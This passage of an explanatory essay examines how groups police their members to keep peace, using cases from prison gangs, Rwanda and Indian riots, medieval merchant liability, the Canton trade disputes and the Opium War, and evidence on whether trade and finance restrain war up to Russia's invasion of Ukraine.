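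The original model has two groups of equal size. In 2015 the political scientist Steven Wilson extended it to any number of groups of any size. A group's size affects how often its members meet each other and how often they meet outsiders. If a minority makes up 10% of a town and people meet at random, only 10% of a minority member's meetings are with his own group, too few for the policing in the example above to work. A member of the majority meets outsiders only 10% of the time, just too rarely for the threat of a spiral to deter him. A minority whose members live and trade mostly among themselves is better able to police its own members.

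Wilson also allows for people who belong to several groups at once. Others may see a dispute between a Muslim weaver and a Hindu weaver as a quarrel between two craftsmen or between two religions. In Wilson's version, people are uncertain which identity the circumstances will make important, and so which game they are about to play. The same blow could then be a matter for the weavers to settle or the start of a religious riot. A provocateur may only need to change how people see an existing dispute.

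### Prison gangs

Prisons are a good place to test the model, because inmates can't take a drug debt to court. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), David Skarbek argues that gangs in California's prisons do much of what courts do elsewhere. When prisons were small, inmates could rely on personal reputation. As the prison population grew, they had to deal with more strangers, and gangs made that possible by taking responsibility for their members.

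A dealer can sell on credit to a member of another gang without knowing him. If the buyer doesn't pay, his gang may settle the debt, make him work it off, beat him or hand him over to the dealer's gang. Gang leaders also forbid unauthorised attacks on members of other gangs. Such an attack can start a riot, after which officials lock the inmates in their cells and the drug trade stops for everybody.

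This matches the model in several respects. Strangers can easily see which group an inmate belongs to but not whether he is reliable, while his own gang knows him and can punish him at any time. The leaders who make the rules also profit from the trade, so they personally bear much of the loss from a lockdown. But the wronged gang demands satisfaction, with the risk of a riot if it is refused, whereas in a pure policing equilibrium it would ignore the offence. Fear of a spiral leads the offender's gang to police its members.

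The comparison is imperfect because prison authorities impose the lockdowns, so part of what restrains the gangs is punishment by a stronger power. Gangs also commit much violence themselves, including beatings to enforce their rules. Skarbek's evidence, which includes inmates' memoirs and official documents, is stronger on how gangs govern their members than on how many riots they have prevented.

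### When policing fails or serves the hardliners

A group that can punish members for attacking outsiders can also punish them for refusing to attack. Schissler reviews research that uses "in-group policing" to cover both kinds of punishment and treats it as a cause of violence. Laitin himself, writing with the sociologist Rogers Brubaker, gave examples from South Africa, Ireland, Palestine and Sri Lanka, where insurgents murdered rivals, dissidents and suspected traitors in their own ranks.

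The evidence from the 1994 genocide in Rwanda is especially strong. Scholars who studied the Hutu perpetrators found that local relationships and pressures within the group explained their participation better than their beliefs about Tutsis did. One of these scholars, Omar McDoom, places the tipping point at when Hutu hardliners began to attack more moderate Hutus in the capital. Similar policing among Hutus in one region after another then drove the violence against Tutsis across the country.

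Fearon and Laitin could reply that their model is about punishing offences against outsiders, and that the hardliners punished the opposite. That is a fair point about definitions, but by making it they would concede that a group can use its power over its members to promote either peace or conflict. Which one it promotes depends on who holds that power and what they would lose in a conflict.

A group may also shield an offender, for example because he has powerful relatives or because it shares in what he stole. Even a small chance of this can make policing fail. In the example above, a one-in-ten chance of escaping punishment reduces the offender's expected loss from 2.16 to 1.94, which is less than his gain. The other group also can't easily see whether he is punished, and if it suspects he isn't, it has no reason to go on ignoring offences.

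Outsiders can give a group reason to restrain its members by holding all of them responsible for what one does, as medieval towns did with one another's merchants. In *Criminal conflict as collective punishment*, Nakao and Chai compare three reasons why avengers might attack people who had nothing to do with a crime: they cannot identify the culprit, they can hurt him more by attacking people close to him, or they want to force his group to police itself. After reviewing historical incidents and recent case studies, Nakao and Chai find the third reason the most compelling.

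Collective punishment gives a group a motive to stop shielding offenders only if handing them over ends the reprisals. If members expect reprisals whatever they do, they gain nothing by giving up offenders and may turn to the hardliners for protection instead.

The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney doubts that peace depends on groups policing their own members. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), he compared Indian cities that had repeated riots between Hindus and Muslims with similar cities that had few. In the peaceful cities, Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same business associations, trade unions, political parties and other organisations. When tension rose, members of both communities worked together to quash rumours and watch over their neighbourhoods. In peaceful Calicut, 83% of the Hindus and Muslims he surveyed said they often ate together, compared with 54% in riot-prone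 Aligarh.

Varshney traces many of these organisations to the mass politics of the 1920s and 1930s, before much of the violence he was trying to explain. This makes it less likely that people mixed more freely because their city was already peaceful. But whatever led people in a city to form joint organisations may also have made it less prone to riots.

Ties across groups can also make policing easier. A Muslim shopkeeper who knows his Hindu neighbours can tell them which young man threw a stone, and they can deal with him before anyone blames Hindus in general. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about segregated towns, where Hindus and Muslims rarely meet but each community keeps firm control of its members. In Fearon and Laitin's model, such towns can be peaceful, while Varshney would expect them to be vulnerable as soon as someone spreads a rumour.

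## What did merchants do when one of them endangered the trade of all?

In medieval Europe, a merchant could lose his goods because someone else from his town had been dishonest abroad. If a trader from Lucca left Florence without paying a debt, a Florentine court could seize the property of any other Luccan in the city. The economic historian Avner Greif calls this the community responsibility system. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, he argues that it allowed strangers from distant towns to give each other credit long before states could enforce their contracts.

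A lender had little else to rely on. His own town's court had no power over a debtor who had gone home, and the court there favoured its own citizens. The two men might never meet again, and the lender couldn't warn everyone the debtor might deal with next.

### How the system worked

Suppose a merchant from town B borrows money in town A and goes home without repaying it. The lender complains to A's court. If the court finds the complaint justified, it impounds the goods of every merchant from B who is in A and demands compensation. B's court then makes its own inquiry. If it fines the defaulter and pays A, A releases the goods. If it protects him, A keeps the goods and stops lending to anyone from B.

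Suppose the debt with interest is 100, and the lender's complaint and A's inquiry cost 10, so A demands 110. B's own inquiry costs 5, so settling costs B 115 in total. If B refuses, its merchants lose their impounded goods and their future trade with A, which B values at ten years' profit.

| Trade between A and B | Goods A can seize | B's yearly profit | Value of future trade | B's loss if it refuses | What B's court does |
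|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 30 | 5 | 50 | 80 | Protects the defaulter |
| Regular | 60 | 8 | 80 | 140 | Pays and fines him |
| Heavy | 300 | 50 | 500 | 800 | Pays and fines him |

When trade is regular, B pays only because A can seize goods as well as stop lending, but when trade is heavy, the threat to stop lending is enough. This fits Greif's finding in the Italian and German records that, as trade grew, towns began to give foreign merchants time to leave before seizing anything. By the early fourteenth century, Florence allowed them a month.

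A debtor who expects his town to fine him 115 for defaulting on a debt of 100 loses 15 by defaulting. The town will fine him even if he defaults on his last voyage before he retires, when he no longer cares about his reputation, because it will still want to trade after he has stopped. Without the fine, he would keep the 100 and leave his neighbours to bear most of the loss. In the in-group policing model of the previous section, the victim's group ignores the offence, whereas here it threatens all of the offender's neighbours to make them act.

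Town A may be tempted to keep the goods even after B has paid. When trade is heavy, A could gain up to 300 this way, less any damage in storage, so B can trust A only if A's future profits from lending are worth more than that gain.

The two courts may also honestly disagree about whether the merchant paid. If B always compensated A, A's court would have reason to invent defaults, and if A always dropped the matter, B's court would have reason to deny real ones. Greif therefore expects some costly interruptions of trade even when nobody cheats. Florentine reprisals ended after a time, even if full compensation had not been paid.

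None of this worked unless the lender could tell who the borrower was and where he came from. There were no passports with photographs, and many people had no surname. But merchants from the same town travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts. At the fairs of Champagne, where traders from northern and southern Europe met, many communities had their own lodgings, scribes and consuls.

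### The evidence from charters, treaties and letters

In the early 1130s Henry I of England gave Londoners the right to take goods from the borough, village or county of a debtor who would neither pay nor come to London to disprove the debt. By 1256, towns with 65% of England's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures. So did 33 of Florence's 44 surviving commercial treaties up to 1300. Under the charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth, a defaulter had to compensate any neighbour whose goods a foreign court had seized over his debt. If he didn't, the town would confiscate his property and expel him.

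Charters and treaties record the rules, but letters and court cases are better evidence that people followed them. Between 1324 and 1333 the mayor of London wrote 139 surviving letters on economic matters, 59 of which mention community responsibility, although only about a quarter concern commercial transactions and the rest concern stolen goods or disputed tolls. Greif counts 36 disputes, confiscations or stoppages of trade between Florence and as many as 25 other cities from 1280 to 1298. Students in Bologna in 1155 and in Florence in 1171 asked for immunity from seizure, even though they had lent and borrowed nothing.

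The Champagne fairs are closer to a test. From 1260 their officials could exclude a defaulter, and also his compatriots if the authorities at home didn't make him pay. The king of France later gave jurisdiction to royal bailiffs, but in 1326 he concluded that this had reduced trade and restored the old system. He had a strong interest in judging the cause correctly, but the fairs had also suffered from wars and competition from trade by sea, so he may have blamed the bailiffs for losses they didn't cause.

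### Did merchants or rulers do the enforcing?

The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie give rulers much more of the credit. In a 2012 article, they argue that the Champagne fairs flourished because the counts of Champagne provided security, property rights and courts open to merchants from anywhere. They also argue that reprisals against whole communities came late and were part of the public legal process.

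Ogilvie also rejects the view that merchant guilds existed to make trade safer. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) summarises her case that guilds lasted because they helped powerful merchants and rulers enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. Rulers sold monopoly privileges, and guilds used them to keep competitors out.

Greif accepts part of this. He writes that guilds such as the Hanseatic League, an association of German trading towns, came to use their power to prevent competition, and he thinks guilds could both protect trade and pursue privileges. He objected more strongly when Edwards and Ogilvie challenged his earlier work on the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who, in his account, jointly refused to employ dishonest agents. In his 2012 reply, he argued that courts were marginal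 to their long-distance business and that his critics had relied on lawsuits about other matters.

The two sides disagree less about the community responsibility system than their dispute suggests. Greif's courts were public bodies that used force, and the question is why they used it for the benefit of foreigners. If a court did so only because a king would otherwise have punished it, we learn little about shared exposure from the case. This may have been true of some English towns, but Florence and Pisa had no king over them. Monopoly privileges could also have strengthened policing, since a merchant with a protected trade has more to lose when a neighbour endangers it.

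Some evidence supports the critics' doubts about a guild's power over its members. Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that guilds had to force their members to join embargoes against cities that mistreated merchants, because any one member could profit by continuing to trade. The Hanseatic League expelled Bremen in 1284 for refusing to join an embargo against Norway, yet Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the League for the next 74 years. Von der Fehr and Harbord think expulsion was seldom necessary, because guilds demanded compensation before they would trade again. In their model, this demand gives the city reason to cheat anyone who breaks the embargo and then settle with the guild as soon as it can, so a merchant who foresees this stays away out of self-interest.

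### Why towns gave it up

The system became harder to run as trade grew. In a large town fewer people knew one another, so it was easier for a stranger to pass as a citizen or for a citizen to deny being one. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, the court held merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry, although they said he had never belonged to their town. Soon afterwards Thomas came to the fair, admitted that he was from Leicester and sued his accusers for damages. They replied that the court had no authority over them because they were Londoners.

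English merchants could avoid this trouble by registering a debt with the royal chancery, but registration was expensive. Greif finds one registered debt for 1257, four for 1269 and 43 for 1271. The rise suggests that lenders were losing confidence in collective liability, though the numbers are small.

Merchants within each town also agreed less about whether the system was worth having. Suppose town A can seize goods worth 300, and one rich merchant owns 200 of that. He bears two-thirds of the loss when a neighbour defaults, but he needs the system least, because foreigners will lend to him based on his own reputation and property. After wealthy merchants gained political control of Florence, they made a series of treaties to end collective liability for debts. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to abolish it.

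England had abolished merchants' liability for the debts of their fellow townsmen in 1275. According to a statute of 1283, merchants had since become poorer because they had no quick way to recover what they had lent. The Crown took many years to build an effective replacement. Some towns kept using the old method anyway, and it appears in 35% of the London mayor's surviving economic letters from the 1360s.

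### Reprisals for piracy

Rich Italian merchants still wanted collective liability for robbery and other abuses, because they had goods abroad to protect. Under the law of reprisal, a victim first asked the offender's home authorities for justice. If they refused, his own ruler could give him a licence to recover his loss from the offender's compatriots. Ferrer i Mallol's *Incidència del cors en les relacions catalanes amb l'Orient (segles XIII-XV)* describes the Catalan court granting such licences to victims of piracy. The practice was still in use in 1452, when a merchant from Lviv got into a dispute in Pera, the Genoese colony beside Constantinople, while bringing home a load of pepper. Carr-Riegel's *Pepper and Reprisals between Poland and Pera (1452)* (2025) reconstructs his case.

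In 1192, Genoese and Pisan raiders robbed Byzantine subjects at Rhodes and then plundered Venetian ships carrying gifts from the sultan of Egypt to the Byzantine emperor. The emperor complained to Genoa. Penna (2017), in *Piracy and reprisal in Byzantine waters*, finds that the emperor took measures against the Genoese living in Constantinople only after Genoa failed to resolve the matter.

A century later Genoa did make amends. In 1289 the Genoese admiral Benedetto Zaccaria captured an Egyptian merchant ship, and the sultan closed Alexandria to the Genoese. Their government disowned the capture, returned prisoners and goods, and obtained a new treaty in 1290. Around the end of the century it also set up an office of robbery, the *Officium Robarie*, to hear claims from Muslims, Jews and Christians whom Genoese ships had wrongfully attacked. The office soon had more claims than it could handle.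 The historian Benjamin Kedar called it an attempt to coexist with violence, which seems fair, because Genoese piracy continued while the government tried to limit the harm to its merchants.

Collective punishment worked badly when it came without a demand the other side was ready to meet. In 1171 the Byzantine emperor imprisoned the Venetians in his empire and confiscated their goods. Venetian trade with the empire stopped, and about twelve years of hostility followed.

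A thief's home city can pay for a stolen cargo, but a killing is harder to settle with money. A Florentine statute of 1325 allowed reprisals for lost goods, damaged property, extortionate taxes and even detention, but not for bodily harm. If the victim's side will accept only the killer, his community has to hand him over instead of paying.

### Canton: two men handed over

Chinese officials at Canton, now Guangzhou, made this demand of European traders. From 1757 the Qing dynasty confined European shipping to that port, where foreigners had to deal with a few licensed Chinese firms, the hong merchants. Officials held these firms responsible for the foreigners' conduct, so they too suffered when a foreigner caused trouble.

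On 24 November 1784 the *Lady Hughes*, a private British ship trading by permission of the East India Company, fired a salute that hit a Chinese boat and fatally wounded two men. The gunner hid, so officials arrested George Smith, who was in charge of the ship's cargo. Samuel Shaw, an American merchant, saw what followed and described it in *Account of the Voyage to China*, held in the Papers of the War Department. The Europeans all sent for armed men from their ships, trade stopped, and Chinese warships lined up opposite the foreigners' quarters. The Europeans demanded Smith's release, but the Chinese refused to free him until they had the gunner.

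The Europeans didn't stay united, and Shaw later complained that private interest had come before the common good. The other nations risked losing a season's trade over a gunner who wasn't theirs. The Chinese authorities also cut off the British quarters, according to Wei (1981). Within days the British handed over the gunner, expecting leniency, and the Chinese strangled him.

The China Project's *Justice during imperial China* summarises the historian Li Chen's evidence against the long-held Western view that the affair proved Chinese officials would take any life in exchange for a Chinese one. Nothing in the East India Company's records suggests that the British didn't know who the gunner was. They hid him, and the officials held Smith to make them hand him over. The gunner had apparently warned that the shot was unsafe, and his officer had ordered him to fire anyway. The British surrendered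 the gunner who had fired the shot, and the officer went free.

The Company did not repeat the concession. Chen's *Law, Empire, and Historiography of Modern Sino-Western Relations* (2009) identifies only one other case of a British offender being handed over to the Chinese, by the Portuguese at Macao in the 1770s.

The Americans faced the same choice in 1821. A Chinese woman selling fruit from a boat drowned after a jar thrown from the American ship *Emily* struck her. Officials demanded the culprit and accused Francis Terranova, an Italian sailor. The captain and the American merchants at first refused to hand him over. Wei describes a hearing that officials held on board the *Emily* with eight hong merchants present. According to USC's *The Terranova Affair*, the Americans gave way once they saw that resistance was damaging trade. The Chinese executed Terranova, and trade resumed.

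The Americans may also have feared that a longer quarrel could lead officials to search the *Emily* and other foreign ships, which carried opium, a drug that was illegal in China. Terranova was also a poor foreigner with few defenders among the American merchants.

The method failed later the same year, after sailors from a British warship, the *Topaze*, killed villagers on an island near the mouth of the river. Wei calls the incident the most serious confrontation between the two sides up to then. British trade stopped for several months, and the Company's staff fled to their ships, afraid that officials would hold them responsible. But the Company had no authority over the Royal Navy and couldn't hand over the sailors. The governor-general eventually stopped demanding the culprits, who had already left.

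### Why the same pressure led to war in 1839

The East India Company lost its monopoly of British trade with China in 1834, and with it the power to discipline British merchants there. Lord Napier, whom London sent to supervise them, soon quarrelled with the Canton authorities. In a dispatch that August, *Lord Napier to Viscount Palmerston*, he reported that the hong merchants had stopped trade before the governor threatened to. Napier withdrew to Macao, and trade reopened.

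In March 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, arrived to end the opium trade. He ordered the foreigners to surrender their opium and threatened to execute the hong merchants if they failed to obtain it. The foreigners offered about 1,000 chests. Lin rejected the offer, confined about 350 foreigners to their quarters and took away their Chinese servants. Charles Elliot, the British superintendent of trade, then told British merchants to hand their opium to him and promised that the Crown would pay for it. He delivered more than 20,000 chests.

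Lin got what he had asked for, but Elliot's promise moved a loss of about £2 million from the merchants to the British government, which had not agreed to bear it. This gave ministers in London a reason to make China pay, and the merchants no longer had cause to regret the confrontation.

Lin also wanted captains to sign bonds accepting that if their ships brought opium, officials would confiscate the cargo and execute those responsible. Elliot forbade British captains to sign and withdrew British shipping from Canton. In July drunken sailors killed a villager, Lin Weixi, near Hong Kong. Commissioner Lin demanded that Elliot hand over the killer. Elliot said he couldn't identify him, and the commissioner cut off the British ships' supplies.

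This time a British official was pressing his own merchants not to submit. In October the captain of the *Thomas Coutts* signed a bond and traded at Canton. When a second British ship, the *Royal Saxon*, tried to do the same in November, a British warship fired a shot to stop it, and a battle with Chinese war junks followed. A full expedition arrived from Britain in 1840. The treaty that ended the war in 1842 made China pay 21 million silver dollars, 6 million of them for the opium.

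In 1784 and 1821 the foreigners had given up one man to save their trade. In 1839 Lin asked them to give up opium, one of their most profitable goods, which paid for much of the tea they bought. He also asked them to accept the death penalty under a legal system they distrusted. His control over the legal trade was also weaker than it looked, because American ships stayed at Canton and carried British goods in and out.

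Many of the private merchants had wanted a war for years. *Merchants of War and Peace*, Song-Chuan Chen's study of the British at Canton, finds that by late 1834 most issues of their newspaper, the *Canton Register*, contained arguments for one. The British government expected its navy to win and had little reason to fear Chinese retaliation in Britain. Stopping trade threatened the merchants at Canton, but it didn't expose the people who decided on war to anything like a catastrophe.

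### When a group gives up its offender

These cases suggest that a group will act against a culprit only if it can identify him, has power over him, expects to gain more from continued trade than from protecting him, and finds the demand acceptable.

| Case | Was the culprit known? | Did the group have power over him? | What the other side demanded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval debtor | Usually, until towns grew | Yes, unless he fled | Payment of the debt | Payment, or a temporary halt in trade |
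| *Lady Hughes*, 1784 | Yes | Yes | One gunner | The British gave him up |
| *Emily*, 1821 | Officials accused one sailor | Yes | One sailor | The Americans gave him up |
| *Topaze*, 1821–22 | Officials blamed the warship's crew | No | The killers | Compromise after months without trade |
| Opium, 1839 | Many merchants took part | Elliot had some | The opium, and bonds carrying the death penalty | Surrender of the opium, then war |

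The disputes over the *Emily* and the *Topaze* make the most useful comparison. Both began in the same port within a few months, over killings by foreign sailors, and officials stopped trade in both. The Americans could hand over a merchant seaman, but the Company could not hand over the navy's men. The comparison isn't exact, because the *Topaze* was a warship and could also defend itself, while the *Emily* could not.

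## Do traders and investors hold their governments back from war?

A war between great powers ruins lenders and exporters on both sides, so they have reason to press their governments for peace. People often wrongly remember the British journalist Norman Angell as claiming, four years before the First World War, that ties of trade and lending had made a great war impossible.

### What Norman Angell argued

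In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell set out to show that conquest no longer paid. His main example, according to *Angell, Ralph Norman* (Ceadel, 2015), was a German army seizing all the gold in the Bank of England. He argued that Germany would lose a thousand times more than it gained, because German firms relied on credit from London and on customers whom the theft would ruin.

Angell thought seizing territory would be no more profitable, because the land and factories would still belong to the people who lived there. He also pointed to the bond market, where Belgium's 3% bonds sold for 96 and Germany's for 82. Investors evidently didn't think a large army made a country's wealth safer.

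The illusion in the title of Angell's *The Great Illusion* was the belief that conquest pays. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* explains that Angell considered war irrational but thought naive beliefs about power kept causing it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes his reply to a critic who cited the World War as evidence against him. Angell said he had never written that war was impossible, and that such a claim would have been "silly rubbish" because wars were raging while he wrote. The misreading has nevertheless persisted, and Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History*, says Angell argued that a war between great powers had become an economic impossibility.

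A government could accept Angell's whole argument and still go to war. He showed that a conqueror had little to gain, but a state may fight because it fears what a rival will do once that rival has grown stronger, as Germany feared Russia.

### London in July 1914

London was then the world's largest capital market. Its merchant banks had guaranteed the debts of traders all over Europe and would have to pay if the traders couldn't. Yet investors hardly reacted to the crisis until its last week. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and Ferguson gives these yields from the *Economist*:

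| Government bonds | 26 June, before the assassination at Sarajevo | 24 July, after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

On 29 July 1914 the chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, told the House of Commons that he had consulted the Bank of England and saw no need for a meeting of bankers (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 July 1914*). The London Stock Exchange closed two days later and stayed closed until January.

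By then the bankers were pleading for neutrality. Lloyd George later recalled that the governor of the Bank of England had begged him to keep Britain out. According to Wickham Steed, the foreign editor of *The Times*, Lord Rothschild pressed the newspaper to tone down its calls for intervention. Steed was a hostile witness, but the newspaper certainly didn't change course. *Drum-Taps* (Newton, 2014) shows that *The Times* and other Conservative papers had been demanding since 27 July that Britain stand by France and Russia.

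The bankers' fears did reach the government. On 31 July the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the French ambassador that British neutrality might be the only way to save European credit from collapse. Many ministers opposed war for reasons of their own. The colonial secretary, Lewis Harcourt, kept a journal of the crisis, which Young edited as *Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*. On 27 July Harcourt thought he could count on 11 ministers, himself included, to break up the Cabinet if necessary to keep Britain out. Two days later he named nine colleagues he was certain would resign with him. Only two ministers resigned over the war.

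Germany's invasion of Belgium did much to change the others' minds, but it also mattered that Britain could no longer save the City of London by staying neutral. On 3 August Grey told the Commons that if Britain fought, it would suffer "but little more" than if it stood aside, because the war would stop its trade with the continent either way. He badly underestimated the harm of fighting, but he was right to compare it with the harm of staying neutral. The bankers dreaded a European war, and by August British restraint couldn't prevent one. They might have achieved more in early July, when there was still time to press Vienna and St Petersburg to settle, but few of them saw any danger then.

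The government soon took over much of the bankers' risk. It postponed payments on bills, and on 13 August it promised to cover the Bank of England's losses on the bills it bought. The Rothschild Archive's *Rothschilds & the First World War* notes that Lloyd George sent for Lord Rothschild that month to discuss what to do. The rescue came too late to explain the decision to go to war, but it gave the City less reason to keep opposing the war.

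### Do bankers always favour peace?

The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argues in *Appeasing Bankers* that financiers dislike war whatever the time or place, and he thinks London's bankers were typical. War tends to bring inflation, public debt and unstable currencies, which all hurt people who lend money.

His cases include the Spanish-American War of 1898, which American bankers opposed, and the Falklands crisis of 1982, when British bankers did not support their ally Margaret Thatcher. In Japan between the world wars, leading financiers tried to hold down military spending. Nationalists murdered a former finance minister and the head of the Mitsui conglomerate in 1932, and rebel soldiers killed the serving finance minister in 1936.

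This is good evidence of what bankers want, but war came in all three cases, so it is much weaker evidence that their governments listen to them. Kirshner also finds that French bankers between the wars urged caution even when caution seemed to go against France's interests. If bankers can restrain the government on only one side, the other side may take advantage, as in the game of chicken.

Britain in the 1930s shows another limit. Ferguson describes merchant banks that still held German bills they could not sell, on which Germany was paying interest but no principal. War would have forced the banks to write these off, and many in the City supported Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain's concessions to Hitler, though the *Economist* and some leading bankers disagreed. Other investors had sold, and the price of German bonds in London began to fall almost as soon as Hitler took office in 1933.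 Investors who expect a war can usually protect themselves more easily by selling than by trying to stop it, and once they have sold, they have less reason to care whether it happens.

### Do countries that trade more fight less?

Bankers' opinions matter less if trade restrains governments directly. Political scientists have tested for this restraint by checking, year by year, whether pairs of countries that trade more have fewer "militarised disputes", which range from threats of force to full war.

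In a 1997 study of the years 1950 to 1985, John Oneal and Bruce Russett examined pairs of countries that shared a border or included a major power. They measured each country's trade with the other as a share of its national income and used the lower share, reasoning that the less dependent country is freer to start a fight. Pairs that traded more had fewer disputes. They later found that, from 1885 to 1992, raising this share by one standard deviation, a typical difference between pairs, lowered the yearly risk of a dispute by roughly 40%.

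Katherine Barbieri had found the reverse in 1996, using data from 1870 to 1938. Close trading partners were considerably more likely to have disputes, though trade made no difference to how often they went to war. But she measured trade between two countries as a share of their total foreign trade, which can give a very different picture:

| | Trade with the rival | All foreign trade | National income | Oneal and Russett's measure | Barbieri's measure |
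|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed economy | 5 | 10 | 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Open economy | 5 | 50 | 100 | 5% | 10% |

Both countries would lose the same amount of trade in a war with the rival, yet by Barbieri's measure the closed one is five times as dependent. Erik Gartzke and Quan Li argued in 2003 that this way of measuring dependence explains much of the disagreement. Another likely reason is that Barbieri did not allow for distance. Neighbours trade more with each other than distant countries do, and they have more to quarrel about.

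*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) treats two countries' trade with each other and their trade with everyone else as separate influences on conflict between them. The main analysis covers 223,788 yearly observations of country pairs between 1950 and 2000, including 1,223 conflicts. Only 134 of these were wars, and the rest were displays or uses of force. The paper compares each conflict with trade four years earlier, so that the conflict can't have caused the low trade, and allows for distance, alliances, democracy and past fighting.

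They then estimate what the risk would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For countries less than 1,000 km apart:

| Level of trade | Yearly chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

More trade between neighbours slightly reduced their risk of conflict, but their growing trade with the rest of the world increased it by more, so the overall risk rose by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 km apart, trade made almost no difference.

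The explanation builds on Fearon's account of war as failed bargaining. In the earlier example, A ran a 25% risk of war because it didn't know how much B minded fighting. An extra loss of 10 that both sides were sure to suffer removed that risk. If war would end trade between A and B, losing that trade can be the extra loss. But if each can buy and sell elsewhere on equally good terms, the extra loss disappears and the risk returns to 25%. Martin and colleagues find that trade between two countries fell by 22% to 38% during a conflict, depending on how they measured it, and took at least ten years to recover, while trade with other countries hardly changed.

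"Make Trade Not War?" finds that two countries are more likely to fight when they trade more with other countries, and less likely to when they trade more with each other. The first finding held up well in the paper's checks, but the second was less robust. It disappeared when the paper compared the same pair of countries over time, which the paper attributes to poor trade data for countries in conflict. It came back when the paper used only changes in trade with outside causes, such as European tariff cuts for poor countries. The first finding isn't settled either, because Oneal and Russett found that greater openness to trade in general went with fewer disputes.

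But a world war would cut off a country's other suppliers too, so Martin and colleagues expect global trade to make such a war less likely, though they can't test this. The City of London faced such a loss in 1914.

### Fear of losing trade

Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about how much they expect to trade in the future than about how much they trade now. Suppose imports from country B are worth 10 a year to country A, and losing them would cost A 5 a year because its factories depend on them. If A expects the trade to last ten years, peace is worth 100. If A expects B to stop selling after the first year, peace is worth 10 for that year minus 5 for each of the next nine, or −35. A would then prefer a war it values at −20 to peace, even though current trade is the same in both cases.

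B could promise to keep selling, but A cannot enforce the promise. This commitment problem gets worse the more A depends on B.

Copeland's best-known case is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Washington froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the oil sales, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The embargo helps explain why and when Japan attacked the United States, but not Japanese aggression in general, because Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and the embargo was a response to Japan's advance into southern Indochina.

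### Trading ports and share portfolios

All these studies share the weakness that countries may trade more because they already get on well. Two studies by the economist Saumitra Jha come closer to showing cause and effect, though both concern ordinary people rather than governments.

In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), Jha compared South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports with other towns. Muslims in the ports had connections across the Indian Ocean that Hindus needed and couldn't copy. A mob could steal a Muslim merchant's goods but not his contacts abroad. Angell made a similar point about conquerors, who could take gold but not the credit that depended on it.

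| Period | Hindu-Muslim riots in medieval ports, compared with other towns |
|---|---|
| 1850–1950 | One-fifth as likely |
| 1950–1995 | Half as likely |

The ports were more peaceful even though their populations were more mixed and Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of the sea trade some two centuries before the first period began. Jha attributes this to local organisations and habits that outlasted the trade. Calicut, the peaceful city in Varshney's study, was one of these ports. Jha also used the location of natural harbours, many of which have since silted up, to check that ports hadn't simply grown up in tolerant places. A good harbour doesn't make people tolerant, but it could have benefited a town in other ways.

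For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Moses Shayo ran an experiment before Israel's March 2015 election. They recruited about 1,350 likely voters and randomly chose roughly three-quarters of them to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 to $100. These participants could trade the assets for up to seven weeks and received no political messages.

About a quarter of the control group voted for left-wing parties, which were more favourable to the peace process. The share was 4 to 6 percentage points higher among people who received assets. They were also less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Jha and Shayo conclude that these people voted differently because following the market had taught them something about what conflict would cost the whole country, not because they wanted to protect their small portfolios.

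Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that owning financial assets can change political attitudes. But the effect is modest, and it can restrain a government only where voters can change its policy. Financiers in 1914 already knew what they stood to lose, but war broke out anyway.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports, and Russian companies earned a large part of their income in Europe. These ties didn't stop President Vladimir Putin from invading Ukraine in February 2022. Moscow's main share index fell by a third in one day, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

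Russia's businessmen had even less influence in 2022 than London's bankers had in 1914. Putin met leading ones in the Kremlin on the day the invasion of Ukraine began, when it was too late for them to object. The board of the oil company Lukoil called for an end to the fighting a week later, but few other large firms spoke out. The businessmen depended on the state for their wealth, and Putin didn't need their support to stay in power. He could also expect others to bear most of the loss from the war.

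He may also have expected the loss to be small. Western sanctions after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 had been mild, and Europe would hurt itself by refusing Russian gas. Trade between Russia and Ukraine had shrunk greatly since 2014, so little was left to lose. After the invasion Russia sold much of its oil to India and China instead, and its economy contracted only slightly in 2022. This fits what Martin and colleagues say about alternative trading partners.

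Dependence on Russian gas restrained the European Union for a time. The EU banned Russian coal from August 2022 and most seaborne Russian crude oil from December, but not gas. Russia meanwhile cut gas deliveries, and by September it had stopped the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany. Prices soared, but European governments went on arming Ukraine and bought liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere. The cut-off mostly hurt Russia. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, lost its best market and in 2023 made its first annual loss in more than two decades.

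### The United States and China

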